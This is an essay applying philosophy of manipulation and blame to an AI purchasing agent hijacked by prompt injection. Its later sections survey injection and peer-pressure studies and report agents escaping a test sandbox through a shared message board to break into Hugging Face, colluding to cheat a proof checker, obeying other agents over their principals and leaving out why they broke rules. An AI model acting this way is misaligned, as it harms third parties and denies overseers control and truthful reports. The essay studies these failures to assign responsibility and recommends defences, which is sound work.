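- In Case 4, Plum had an ordinary upbringing but lives in a deterministic universe, where past events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including his decision.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible. It should not matter whether the scientists interfere today or did so decades ago, or whether scientists or neighbours shaped him. If that is right, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and nor is anyone else in a deterministic universe. The philosopher Kristin Mickelson divides the argument into three steps. Pereboom first uses Case 1 as a counterexample to a proposed set of conditions for acting freely, then generalises to every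 such set, and finally explains why none of them could work.

Compatibilists think that people can be responsible in a deterministic universe, and incompatibilists think that they can't. The purchasing agent's developer would gain little if incompatibilists were right. If Pereboom is right, determinism removes deserved blame from everyone, including thieves and companies that nobody has manipulated. The developer can instead use the judgment about Case 1, that manipulation excuses Plum in particular.

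### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth has decided, through years of careful reflection, that she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. After ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any competing ones. Beth wakes up as Ann's psychological twin. She now loves long hours, and she approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

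Mele thinks Ann and Beth are not equally autonomous, even though they now have the same values. Ann acquired hers by living and thinking, whereas the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to decide what to value. On his view, a person's autonomy depends on her history as well as her present state of mind.

The story is about autonomy, and nobody in it gets hurt. But suppose the new Beth ignores a sick friend to finish a paper. It would be hard to blame her for this as we would blame Ann, at least until Beth has had time to live with her new values and reconsider them.

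### Bypassed reasoning, implanted values and ignorance

On one explanation, manipulation excuses people because it bypasses their reasoning. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, quote a definition on which bypassing occurs when someone's actions do not depend causally on their own beliefs, desires, deliberations and decisions. Their standard example is a drug that gives someone a desire to kill.

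Mele's case suggests a different explanation, that the person acted on values that were not her own. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) combines the two explanations in a list of conditions that together are enough for responsibility. The conditions are that the person has direct control over the act, knows what she is doing, grasps its moral significance and can understand reactions such as guilt and indignation, and that her motives do not come from manipulation that bypassed her reasoning.

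Neither explanation covers ordinary deception. A pharmacist might unknowingly give a patient poison because somebody relabelled the tablets. Her reasoning works normally and her values are unchanged. Her excuse is blameless ignorance, which depends on her having had no reason to check. If the seal on the bottle was visibly broken, that excuse is much weaker.

All of these explanations could apply to a hijacked agent. An injected command resembles an implanted value because it gives the agent an aim its user never set, although that aim may last for only one task. A false claim that the supplier has changed banks does not change the agent's aims and resembles the relabelled bottle.

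### The manipulator as the true source

In a 2017 article, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed that manipulation excuses its victim because it makes someone else the true source of the act. They compare two men in a deterministic universe. Danny, conceived in the usual way, finds a wallet at 30, thinks about returning it and decides to keep the $500 inside. Manny does the same after an identical life, but a goddess, Diana, assembled the atoms of the zygote he grew from so that he would steal the money on that day.

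Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, explain how the proposal separates the two. The causal source of an event is the earlier factor with the strongest and most stable connection to it. Danny's decision is the source of his theft, because he would have kept the money in rain or snow, though perhaps not in front of a police officer. The connection between Manny's decision and his theft is just as easily broken, but Diana can foresee the police officer and arrange things differently, so her plan has the stronger connection to the theft. On this account, people are responsible for an act only if their own decision is a causal source of it. Danny is therefore responsible and Manny is not. This would answer Pereboom, since determinism alone does not stop a person from being the source of what he does.

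Tierney and Glick object that the account mixes two measures that can give different results. Reliability is how far the outcome varies with the decision when circumstances stay the same, and stability is whether that connection holds when circumstances change. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because if he had chosen another day or method, the murder would have changed accordingly. The boss's decision is the more stable cause, because the fee gives the assassin a reason to carry out the murder even if circumstances change. If stability determines responsibility, the assassin is not responsible for the murder he commits. Tierney and Glick conclude that any way of ranking the two measures either produces verdicts like this or undermines the reply to Pereboom.

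Blomberg raises a different objection, based on Mele's original version of the story, in which Diana is extremely intelligent but controls only the make-up of the zygote. She works out from the state of the universe and the laws of nature that this exact zygote will bring about the result thirty years later. Her plan would have failed if the circumstances had been slightly different, so the connection between her act and the result is very fragile. Yet she seems fully responsible, because she knew what would happen and wanted it. Blomberg infers that responsibility depends on foresight and intention, and that a strong causal connection matters only because it usually makes foresight easier.

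The quotation case shows the same conflict between measures. The thief's text determines which account receives the money, so on reliability the thief is the obvious source. But the developer's decision about the payment check determines whether any thief can succeed. If the developer had required approval for new accounts, the money would have stayed where it was in almost any circumstances. Deery and Nahmias's account does not clearly favour either party, so it would be unwise to rely on it to clear anyone of blame.

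### McKenna's reply

These explanations all assume that manipulated people have an excuse. Michael McKenna rejects that assumption in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008). He calls a reply soft-line if it looks for some difference between Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. He thinks such replies eventually fail, because whenever a compatibilist names a new condition for responsibility, an opponent can rewrite the story so that the manipulated person meets it. A hard-line reply says that a manipulated person who still meets all the conditions is responsible.

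McKenna supports this by taking the cases in reverse order. In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary man who thought about a murder and committed it, and it is far from obvious that he is not responsible. If nothing relevant changes between Case 4 and Case 1, it is not obvious that he lacks responsibility in Case 1 either. Tierney and Glick point out that anyone who takes this position has to defend a claim that many people find counterintuitive.

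The hard line is more persuasive for Plum than for the pharmacist. Plum knows that he is killing someone and can weigh reasons for and against it. McKenna's argument gives no reason to blame a person who does not know what she is doing. It would also barely apply to most injected agents. An agent that mistakes a seller's sentence for its user's order is wrong about who is entitled to instruct it, so it is not reasoning well in the relevant sense.

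### Less blame, no blame and shared blame

An excuse can mitigate (lessen blame) or exculpate (remove blame entirely). A man who hits someone after an hour of deliberate provocation has a mitigating excuse. The pharmacist with the relabelled bottle has an exculpating one if she had no reason for suspicion. Philosophers writing about Plum mostly ask whether he is responsible at all, but real manipulation is often partial. If a fraudster rushes and flatters someone into breaking a rule, that person usually deserves some blame, but less than if he had thought of it himself.

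According to Blomberg, the blame a manipulated person escapes need not fall on the manipulator. He rejects what he calls the "pie model", in which a wrong carries a fixed amount of blame to be divided among those responsible. If two people plan and carry out a robbery together, each can deserve full blame for it, and if one of them turns out to have an excuse, the other's guilt stays the same.

Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed total shared among those who owe it. If a court orders $40,000 in compensation, the buyer cannot collect it twice, so one company's payment reduces what the others have to pay. People arguing about hijacked agents can easily treat blame as if it were shared out in the same way. The thief may well be fully to blame, but it doesn't follow that the developer is blameless.

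### Stringer and Omar

Blomberg focuses on the manipulator, and his main example borrows characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants a man called Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, while Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer also knows Omar well enough to estimate an 80% chance that he will kill Mouzone once he learns the truth, so Stringer tells him. Omar's desire for revenge is not irresistible, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him.

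Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of success. He argues that Stringer is equally responsible for the killing in both cases. The steps are as follows:

1. People directly control only simple acts, such as moving a finger or speaking.
2. They become responsible for the results when the act causes a result in roughly the way they intended and foresaw. Blame for the act extends to the result on the same terms.
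3. When Stringer shoots, he moves a finger, intending and foreseeing Mouzone's death. The bullet does the rest, and nobody doubts that he is to blame for the killing.
4. When Stringer talks to Omar, he moves his lips and tongue with the same intention and the same foresight. Omar does the rest.
5. So Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in the second case too. Omar is also fully to blame, whereas a gun cannot be.

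"Fully" here means without any excuse and in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. It does not mean "solely".

The argument assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Some philosophers reject this assumption, and without it Stringer would be to blame only for trying, whichever method he used. The assumption also matters for developers. Suppose two companies leave out the same payment check and a thief happens to attack only one of them. Those who reject the assumption would blame both companies equally for deciding to leave it out.

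One objection is that Omar's behaviour is much less predictable than a bullet's. If he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house, he might have gone home. Blomberg answers that a plan's fragility does not excuse the planner. Someone who kills with an absurdly complicated contraption is still a murderer if it works as he intended.

Blomberg also rejects the autonomy doctrine in criminal law. He quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who says that when one person influences another who is of responsible age, sane, fully informed and under no pressure, the second person "replaces him as the responsible actor". This is close to Hart and Honoré's formula about free and informed acts. Blomberg believes that every legal system he knows of would let Stringer off for telling Omar the truth. If Stringer had lied to Omar instead, he could be convicted of instigating murder in the United States,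 and as a perpetrator alongside Omar in Germany. Blomberg finds no moral difference between the truth and the lie if Stringer's aim and foresight are the same. He allows that the doctrine may still be sensible legal policy, since courts judge after the event and cannot easily tell what someone like Stringer foresaw.

His conclusion counts against the seller's staff who planted the instruction in the quotation. If acting through a free human being does not relieve Stringer of responsibility, it is hard to see how acting through software could relieve them. They meant the money to go to their account, and it went there in the way they had planned.

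Blomberg mostly discusses people who intend another person's wrong, but he thinks it plausible that someone can also be responsible for another's wrong through recklessness or negligence, and then deserves less than full blame. In an example he takes from the philosopher Holly Smith, a doctor fails to tell a colleague about a new finding that the usual treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment and a baby suffers. Smith holds the doctor to blame for the harm, and Blomberg adds that the doctor is equally to blame for the colleague's use of the treatment, though the colleague may be entirely innocent.

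### How people judge manipulated acts

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people share these judgments. In Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality* (2015), 78 people read about a government that destroyed farm machinery and food stores, causing a severe shortage. Hungry industrial workers then raided a village, stole its food and killed people. Half read that the government had planned all this to start a war, and the other half read that the damage was an accident. The workers knew nothing about any plan and were equally hungry in both versions. Even so, participants agreed less that the workers deserved blame when the government had planned the raid (an average of 4.35) than when the shortage was an accident (5.32).

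In a second study, with 334 people, the government always planned a raid, but in one version the workers attacked a different village from the one it intended. Participants blamed the workers slightly more for attacking the unintended village (4.27) than the intended one (3.89), and blamed the government about the same in both versions. A manipulator's intention seems to lessen the manipulated person's blame most when that person does exactly what the manipulator wanted.

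Phillips and Shaw then tested the idea behind the pie model, that the workers get less blame because the government absorbs it. They used four stories with 189 people and repeated the test with 405. The reduced blame was partly explained by how far participants thought the manipulator had made the others do it, but not by how wrongly they thought the manipulator had acted. This fits Blomberg's view that blame does not come in a fixed amount.

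Murray and Lombrozo ran seven experiments, with 480 people in each, to find which feature of manipulation matters most. They used six stories. In one, something falls from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee at a Manhattan café, and he then knocks over a table to kill another customer, Cedric. Participants rated responsibility from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and the researchers combined their answers about moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation into one score. The table gives the average scores for the second person in the chain (the businessman, in the Manhattan story) in cases where he meant to kill.

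| What changed about the first cause | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| From a non-human accident (a pigeon drops a nut) to a full mind-control plot (a tourist drops a drug) | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| From foreseeing the second person's action to intending it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| From intending only that action to intending the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| From exploiting the second person's surroundings to controlling his mind | 5.42 | 3.63 |

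Bypassing had by far the largest effect, and only bypassing pushed the average below neutral. Even then the average was well above 1, so participants as a group treated mind control as a strong but incomplete excuse. When the tourist merely exploited the businessman's fear of being scalded, participants evidently held both men responsible for the death, giving high scores of 5.90 to the first person and 5.42 to the second.

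These results also bear on Pereboom's argument. Murray and Lombrozo point out that participants thought manipulation removed responsibility only if it bypassed the manipulated person's reasoning, which ordinary determinism does not do. If so, Case 1 and Case 4 differ in a way that ordinary people care about. McKenna would answer that popular opinion cannot settle what people deserve.

Fincham and Shultz (1981) found that people put less blame on earlier contributors to a harm if the person who directly caused it acted voluntarily. Phillips and Shaw add that people blame someone less for selfishness when he works through an intermediary, even if he knew what the intermediary would do. Ordinary judgment therefore somewhat favours the autonomy doctrine over Blomberg's view. It is unclear how much the later person's intentions matter, and Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*,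 describes the findings on that point, including Fincham and Shultz's, as apparently contradictory.

All this research used stories about people, and the stories were often violent and sometimes bizarre. It suggests how a jury might react to a manipulated clerk, but provides much less evidence about how one might react to a company whose software a thief has manipulated, because participants never had to judge whoever had trained or equipped the manipulated person.

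### Why the agent's excuse stops with the agent

Each explanation of why manipulation excuses depends on something that happened to a particular mind. The scientists changed Plum's reasoning, the brainwashers replaced Beth's values, and whoever relabelled the bottle kept the pharmacist ignorant. In the quotation case, the thief's text did something comparable to the purchasing agent but nothing to the developer's staff. They had designed the agent months earlier, with their reasoning and values intact, and had decided what it could pay and whether a person had to approve new accounts, so any excuse the agent has doesn't extend to them.

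The same is true in ordinary employment. A new clerk who pays a forged invoice may be blameless because nobody told her to ring the supplier first. Her innocence does not excuse the manager who gave her access to the bank account and skipped the training. But if the pie model is wrong, the blame she escapes does not automatically pass to the manager, whose conduct has to be judged separately.

The result would change if the thief had manipulated the developer's own people. Suppose he posed as a hospital and got an engineer to switch off the payment check by convincing her that it was holding up urgent medical supplies. She would then have her own excuse, and its strength would depend on how convincing his story was. The same would be true of a clerk at the buyer's office if the hijacked agent's summary misled him.

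The same argument applies to the seller's side. In variant (b), where an outsider hijacked the seller's agent, that agent was manipulated too, but its developer was not. That developer, like the purchasing agent's, needs an excuse of its own.

A jury could easily miss this. People say that "the company fell for a scam" when its software did, and anyone who thinks of the company as the manipulated party may give it the leniency that participants gave the hungry workers. That leniency is reasonable if a thief deceives a company's chief accountant, but less reasonable if the company had plenty of time to decide, without being deceived, how its software should treat messages from strangers.

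### Excuses of the developer's own

The developer's best moral defence is that it blamelessly did not know about this quotation or this thief. But the pharmacist's ignorance excuses her only if she had no reason to check, and the developer's does not excuse it if it should have expected instructions of this kind. A company that released a payment agent in 2026 could hardly have been unaware of prompt injection. It might still have been unaware of a particular weakness, such as a disguise that no researcher had described, and that would excuse its failure to guard against that weakness.

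Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. Philosophers trace blame for an act back to an earlier choice, as with a driver who is too drunk to see a pedestrian but chose to drink. A developer that did not know how its agent would respond to hostile messages, because it chose not to test the agent against them, is in a similar position.

Holly Smith's doctor example shows how one company behind the purchasing agent can have an excuse that another lacks. Suppose the model maker knows that its model follows instructions in a certain kind of disguised text and doesn't tell its customers. If the agent's developer asked sensible questions and ran sensible tests, it resembles the colleague who used the treatment in good faith, and only the developer has an excuse. If the model maker published a warning and the developer ignored it, their positions are reversed.

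A developer might instead say that no better design existed. That fairly answers the complaint that the model obeyed the thief, but not the complaint that a payment check was missing. The developer could also have chosen not to offer unattended payments. The defense therefore depends on whether it was reasonable to release the agent as it was, given its value to customers. Companies reasonably sell many products that sometimes fail. If the developer told a buyer that the agent was safe, that buyer has more to complain about than one who understood the risk and insisted on fast payments to new suppliers.

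### Blaming the agent

Some people would put part of the blame on the agent itself, one of the candidates on Shapira and colleagues' list. In Murray and Lombrozo's first experiment, the second link in the chain was sometimes an animal, an object or a robot. Its average responsibility score was 2.06 when someone had manipulated it and 2.61 when nobody had. These scores are low but above the minimum, partly because participants were more willing to say that such things cause harm than that they are morally responsible for it.

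Blomberg's conditions suggest what someone would have to show before blaming an AI agent. A purchasing agent controls its payments in some sense, can describe what it is doing, and can produce a competent explanation of why theft is wrong. It is much harder to tell whether it understands guilt or indignation or only writes about them well, and whether any of its aims are its own. Someone could reasonably be unsure whether to blame a very capable agent, but there is little reason to blame a simple one that reads quotations and fills in payment forms.

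The developer gains little even if the agent deserves some blame. Blomberg argues that Omar's guilt does not reduce Stringer's, and by the same reasoning an agent's blame would not reduce a careless developer's. The autonomy doctrine would help the developer more, but it applies only when a later actor fully knows what it is doing, and the thief's trick worked because the agent lacked that knowledge. The developer therefore cannot easily claim both that its agent was innocently tricked and that the agent is the one to blame.

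A company that trained an agent to follow instructions would also be badly placed to blame the agent for that habit. Todd's *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012) starts from the observation that it seems very strange for manipulators to blame the people they have manipulated. Todd uses this to argue for incompatibilism. Other philosophers have disputed his explanation, but many of them accept the observation.

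### Training and Plum's neuroscientists

The developer may have been more than a bystander to the manipulation, because the thief exploited dispositions that somebody had given the agent. A model maker trains its model to follow instructions, since a model that ignored them would be useless. A developer then adds standing instructions and tools. The injection triggers the model's trained tendency to follow instructions. In Pereboom's Case 2, neuroscientists gave Plum the dispositions that later led him to kill, and in the version of Case 1 that Mickelson quotes, they also created him. In this respect, the companies behind the agent look more like the neuroscientists than like Plum.

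Beth is a better comparison for the injection than for training. The injection replaces the aim a user chose for a working agent, and the brainwashers likewise replaced values Beth already had. A language model has no earlier character for training to erase. The agent therefore resembles Plum in its origins and Beth when it is attacked. The model maker and the developer are responsible for shaping it, and the thief for redirecting it.

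The neuroscientists wanted White dead, or at least knew that their interference would kill her, whereas the model maker did not want the buyer's money to reach a thief and did not know that this payment would take place. Blomberg's argument for full blame depends on intending and foreseeing the result, so it does not apply to the model maker. The model maker also did not choose every disposition it created. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that models often rely on how a text sounds, and presumably no engineer meant to teach them that.

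A modified version of Pereboom's story is closer to the case of an AI agent. Suppose the neuroscientists have no wish to hurt anyone. They make Plum helpful and inclined to do what he is told, then hire him out to companies as a purchasing clerk. They know that thieves send clerks false instructions and that Plum sometimes obeys strangers, but they do not know how to cure him of this. One day he follows a thief's instructions and pays him. Plum has a strong excuse, perhaps a complete one. The neuroscientists are not murderers or thieves, but few people would accept "Plum was manipulated" as their defence. They would have to explain what they told the companies about him and why they let him make large payments alone.

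In this version the neuroscientists are negligent at worst, or reckless if they knew the danger was serious and ignored it, so they deserve less blame than the thief. If they warned every client and recommended a limit on payments, they may deserve none, and the question becomes how much blame the company deserves for giving Plum its bank details anyway. Responsibility for AI agents can be divided in the same way. The model maker is responsible for the dispositions it trained and for what it disclosed about them, and the developer is responsible for the tools and limits it added. How much either should have foreseen depends partly on how often such agents give in to manipulation in tests.

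## Tests of whether AI agents yield to other agents

Each published test in which one agent obeys another makes it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know the risk. Some tests also compare designs, which helps to show what a careful developer would have done. The tests are less useful for estimating how often a particular company's agent would give in, because many used a few runs, a single model or an artificial set-up.

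### Harmful requests from a peer agent

In a widely cited test, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to get agents to install software that gives an attacker control of a computer (*The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, 2025). They tried three methods: making the request directly to an agent, hiding it in a document the agent would consult while answering an ordinary question, and having one agent read the hidden text and pass the request to a second agent that could run commands.

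The paper exists in two versions with very different results. The table gives the share of models that installed the software.

| Route | Earlier version (17 models) | Later version (18 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Planted document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Request from a peer agent | 82.4% | 100% |

In the later version, a model counts as vulnerable if it installed the software even once in up to 18 attempts, so a model that refused 17 times and then gave in gets the same result as one that never refused. This rule may explain part of the rise between versions. The 100% figure therefore means that every model tested can be hijacked this way, but it does not measure how often that happens. Still, requests from a peer agent worked on the most models in both versions.

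Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama models recognised the planted text as malicious and refused it, but complied when a peer agent passed on the request. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. But the second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so it may have complied because the researchers had put the first agent in charge. If so, the developer of such a system would be easier to blame than if the cause were an unexplained tendency to trust other agents, because the developer chose to let an agent that reads strangers' documents give orders to one that can install software.

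All the models in that test date from mid-2025 or before. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes a 2026 test of newer models by the company AE Studio. Coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping a digital key secret. The solution was on a forum of 24 other agents, where newcomers were first asked to hand over the key and run an installation script. The coding agents gave up the key in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums.

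One model, GPT-6.1-Sol, refused in all 50 trials, while cheaper models accounted for much of the leaked material. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, and AE Studio tried only one kind of trick. Even so, a developer choosing a model in late 2026 could have bought one that resisted this trick much better than its rivals, and might have to explain why it chose a less resistant one.

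### Two robots and one model call

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied simulated household robots controlled by a language model. Two robots, Alice and Bob, had to put food in a fridge. The researchers added a false safety notice to what Alice could see, which led the robots to break a mug and an egg. The notice did not appear in Bob's view, but Bob still took part in the destruction in all five runs. On average Bob attempted more of it than Alice did, so an observer could have wrongly concluded that the attack targeted Bob.

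Both robots shared a single model call. The model received one text listing what Alice and Bob each saw, and wrote an action for each. Nobody sent Bob a message. If an agent is a system that plans and acts, this was arguably one agent with two bodies, not one agent corrupting another. The developer of such a system could blame whoever planted the notice, but not another company's agent, because no such agent was involved.

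The effect ran in only one direction. When the researchers put the notice in Bob's view instead, Alice never joined in. They attribute this to the order of the text, saying the model had already chosen Alice's action before it reached Bob's notice. But in a single call, the model receives the whole text before it writes anything, so the cause remains unclear.

The researchers then gave each robot its own model call, which makes it more natural to speak of two agents. Bob joined the destruction in none of five runs, compared with three of five when the researchers repeated the test with a shared call. But the robots still shared a memory. The researchers rewrote the notice to suggest that breaking the egg would protect the food Bob was carrying, and Alice's call copied this false warning into the shared memory. In one run out of five, Bob then broke the egg after finishing its own task, which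 is a better example of cross-agent injection than the five runs that attracted attention.

Five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often things go wrong. If the true rate were 55%, all five runs would still go wrong about one time in twenty, and if it were 45%, there would be about the same chance that none did. The experiments also used one small model, GPT-4o-mini, in one simulated kitchen. They give developers good reason to keep untrusted text out of a call that controls several machines, but they don't show how likely an accident would be in a real warehouse.

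### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could hack, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some got stuck and began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. They then exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet and searched for the answers to their test.

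Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated on OpenAI's premises. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and 700 joined the attack.

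The messages changed what some agents did. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's system because it reasoned that its task did not cover harming an outside company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no human had authorised anything. Other agents read the same board, judged the activity to be wrong and left. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

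The episode resembles variant (c) of the quotation case, in which the seller's agent devises the instruction without any human intending it. But here OpenAI had built and deployed the agents on both sides, so it could not say that someone else's agent had misled its own. Hugging Face had no part in the test.

OpenAI had warnings of the general danger, though it can argue that the agents used software flaws that nobody knew about. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test and to agents using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the store, and OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. The company made repairs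 and resumed testing on 7 July. It says that the leaders handling the outage did not realise the significance of the message board, and it accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. That explanation is a better defence of those leaders than of the company, since other employees had seen the board.

OpenAI could also have taken better precautions. In later experiments, it found that using the instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. It had left these off to measure the models' full abilities. This was sensible, since a company needs to know what its models can do, but leaving them off made reliable containment more important.

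### Agents that watched their teammates

During the breach, one agent noted that an exploit was outside the intended scope but that its peers were doing it, and decided to continue. Check Point, a security company, set out to measure this kind of influence. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by its research engineer Laurmaa, describes an agent on a finance team that had to write a report. The file it needed was in a folder it had been told not to open, so the right course was to say it was stuck and ask for help.

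Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers wrote all the teammates' messages, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times while changing one thing. The last column of the table shows the rate without the pressure in the same series of runs.

| What the teammates did | Agent opened the folder | Without the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the ban no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
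| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% | 33% |
| Asked for a favour in return for earlier help | 17% | 33% |
| One backed the rule, then broke it | 48% | 33% |
| Four backed the rule, then broke it | 74% | 44% |
| Eight backed the rule, then broke it | 98% | 44% |

Arguing with the agent made it more obedient to the rule. Watching teammates abandon the rule made it less obedient, even though they gave no reasons and didn't ask it to follow them. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like a sign of new information, whereas an argument is easy to recognise as pressure.

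The drop after direct arguments seems to contradict the results of Lupinacci and colleagues, whose peer requests worked on every model. Differences between the tests could explain this. Check Point's agent had an explicit rule and dealt with equals, while the agent in the earlier test was set up to serve the agent making the request. The models were also of different ages. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that peers are always persuasive or that agents will always follow a good rule, since their behavior depends heavily on who they think is in charge.

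In more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's change of mind, the agent never cited a teammate as its reason. In about 90% of them it gave no reason, and in the rest it cited an unverified message saying that the ban had ended. An investigator who read only that agent's log would miss the influence. In AE Studio's test, too, only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the key told their users without being asked, though all 43 admitted it when asked directly. An agent may truthfully report what it did without reliably explaining why. Somebody has to keep the messages that each agent read so that a buyer or a court can work out whose agent influenced whose.

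The 98% figure comes from a scenario that Check Point adjusted so that the agent would open the folder about half the time without any pressure, because an undecided agent is easier to sway. An agent that almost never breaks a rule might react much less to pressure. The test also used only one model and one office task, and Check Point has an interest in the problem looking serious because it sells software that blocks such actions.

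Scripted teammates are also a limitation because they cannot answer the agent's objections or change tactics. Check Point partly addressed this by showing the agent messages written by other agents that had actually broken the rule, and these were as influential as the scripted ones. But a fixed script still leaves out teammates that notice something is wrong and warn everyone.

### Teammates that can answer back

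*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which a hundred live agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared their results. One agent found how to get false proofs past the automatic checker, and the method spread through the shared library and private messages. Other agents helped expose the cheating by examining the suspicious proofs, warning their teammates and filing complaints.

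It can be hard to tell whether agents that misbehave together have influenced one another. *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports on a Stanford and Georgia Tech study in which pairs of agents checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the researchers kept messages too short to include one, so an honest pair would earn nothing. Pairs colluded to break the rule in 94% of task sequences.

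How pairs of agents came to break the rule varied by model. With GPT-5.6-Luna, one agent usually broke the rule and received the bonus, and its partner then copied it. Pairs running Claude Opus 4.6 mostly broke the rule without discussing it, apparently because each agent had reached the same conclusion by itself. Only the first pattern is clearly a case of one agent yielding to another. In the second, an agent's developer would have trouble blaming the partner, since the agent might well have broken the rule alone.

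Agents also refuse. Some resisted manipulation in the field, when Hackerbot-claw attacked them, and others did so in Shapira and colleagues' live laboratory.

### Why injection may never be fully preventable

A developer might respond to these results by promising a better-trained model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a reason to doubt that training can ever solve the problem completely. They back their informal argument about false but plausible claims with a proof, which works as follows when applied to the purchasing agent:

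1. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one, the supplier really has changed banks. In the other, a thief wrote the message.
2. Since the agent sees the same thing in both, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both.
3. It wrongly pays the thief with probability *p*, and wrongly refuses the honest supplier with probability 1 − *p*.
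4. The two error rates always add up to 1, so any training that reduces one of them increases the other.

The proof depends on the two situations being indistinguishable, and it does not show that such pairs always exist. A strong reply is to give the agent more ways of checking. If somebody rings the supplier on a known number, the two situations no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this but point out that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims. Their point is strongest for an agent that runs all of someone's affairs. It is weaker for a purchasing agent, which can do only a few dangerous things, so a developer can attach a check to each.

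Another reply is that an imperfect defence can still be worth having. In a further experiment, an agent received a colleague's email with two requests. The agent was allowed to carry out one, but its user had not approved the other, which was to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. Clear instructions evidently help when there is no attack, since these rates fell to 12% and zero when the user stated that outside messages needed approval.

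An agent that resists fixed attacks may still yield to an attacker who adapts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Fixed emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in under 1% of cases. They then had a second copy of the same model rewrite each email in response to the assistant's behaviour, with three separate attempts of up to 15 rounds, and the success rate rose to 96.7%. The best of these emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases without further changes. A developer that tests its agent only against a fixed list of old attacks could therefore get an excellent score but learn very little about how vulnerable the agent is.

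Training a model to resist injection can also make it more vulnerable. The researchers compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injection. When emails falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, the original model sent unauthorised replies 54% of the time and SecAlign did so 88% of the time. This result covers one training method applied to one model, and GPT-6.1-Sol's refusals suggest that other methods work better. Still, a developer would be rash to rely on training alone to protect a bank account.

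### What reasonable care would involve

If a developer has to expect that its agent will sometimes be hijacked, a court judging whether the developer took enough care will probably ask what a hijacked agent could do. The developer can limit the agent's privileges so that some actions are impossible whatever the agent reads, and require confirmation for risky actions that the agent must be able to take.

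Advice given after the breach is similar. OpenAI's technical report recommends giving each system only the access it needs and using several independent controls, so that one failure is not enough to cause a breach. It also describes a review feature in which a second model examines risky actions and either blocks them or asks the user. Laurmaa recommends enforcing access rules outside the model and treating other agents' messages as untrusted. In *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), the law firm Allens tells company boards to set boundaries that an agent cannot cross and warns against relying on general alignment training. None of this advice is legally binding, but a developer that ignored all of it would struggle to describe its design as normal practice.

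Courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm it would prevent. Suppose the buyer in the quotation case pays 100 new accounts a year, and an employee takes ten minutes to confirm each one. At $60 an hour, the checks would cost about $1,000 a year. They would be worth that cost if they prevented one $40,000 theft every 40 years. The test results do not give this buyer's actual risk, but it would have to be lower than that to justify leaving the checks out. For an agent that makes thousands of tiny payments, a cap on the daily total might be more sensible.

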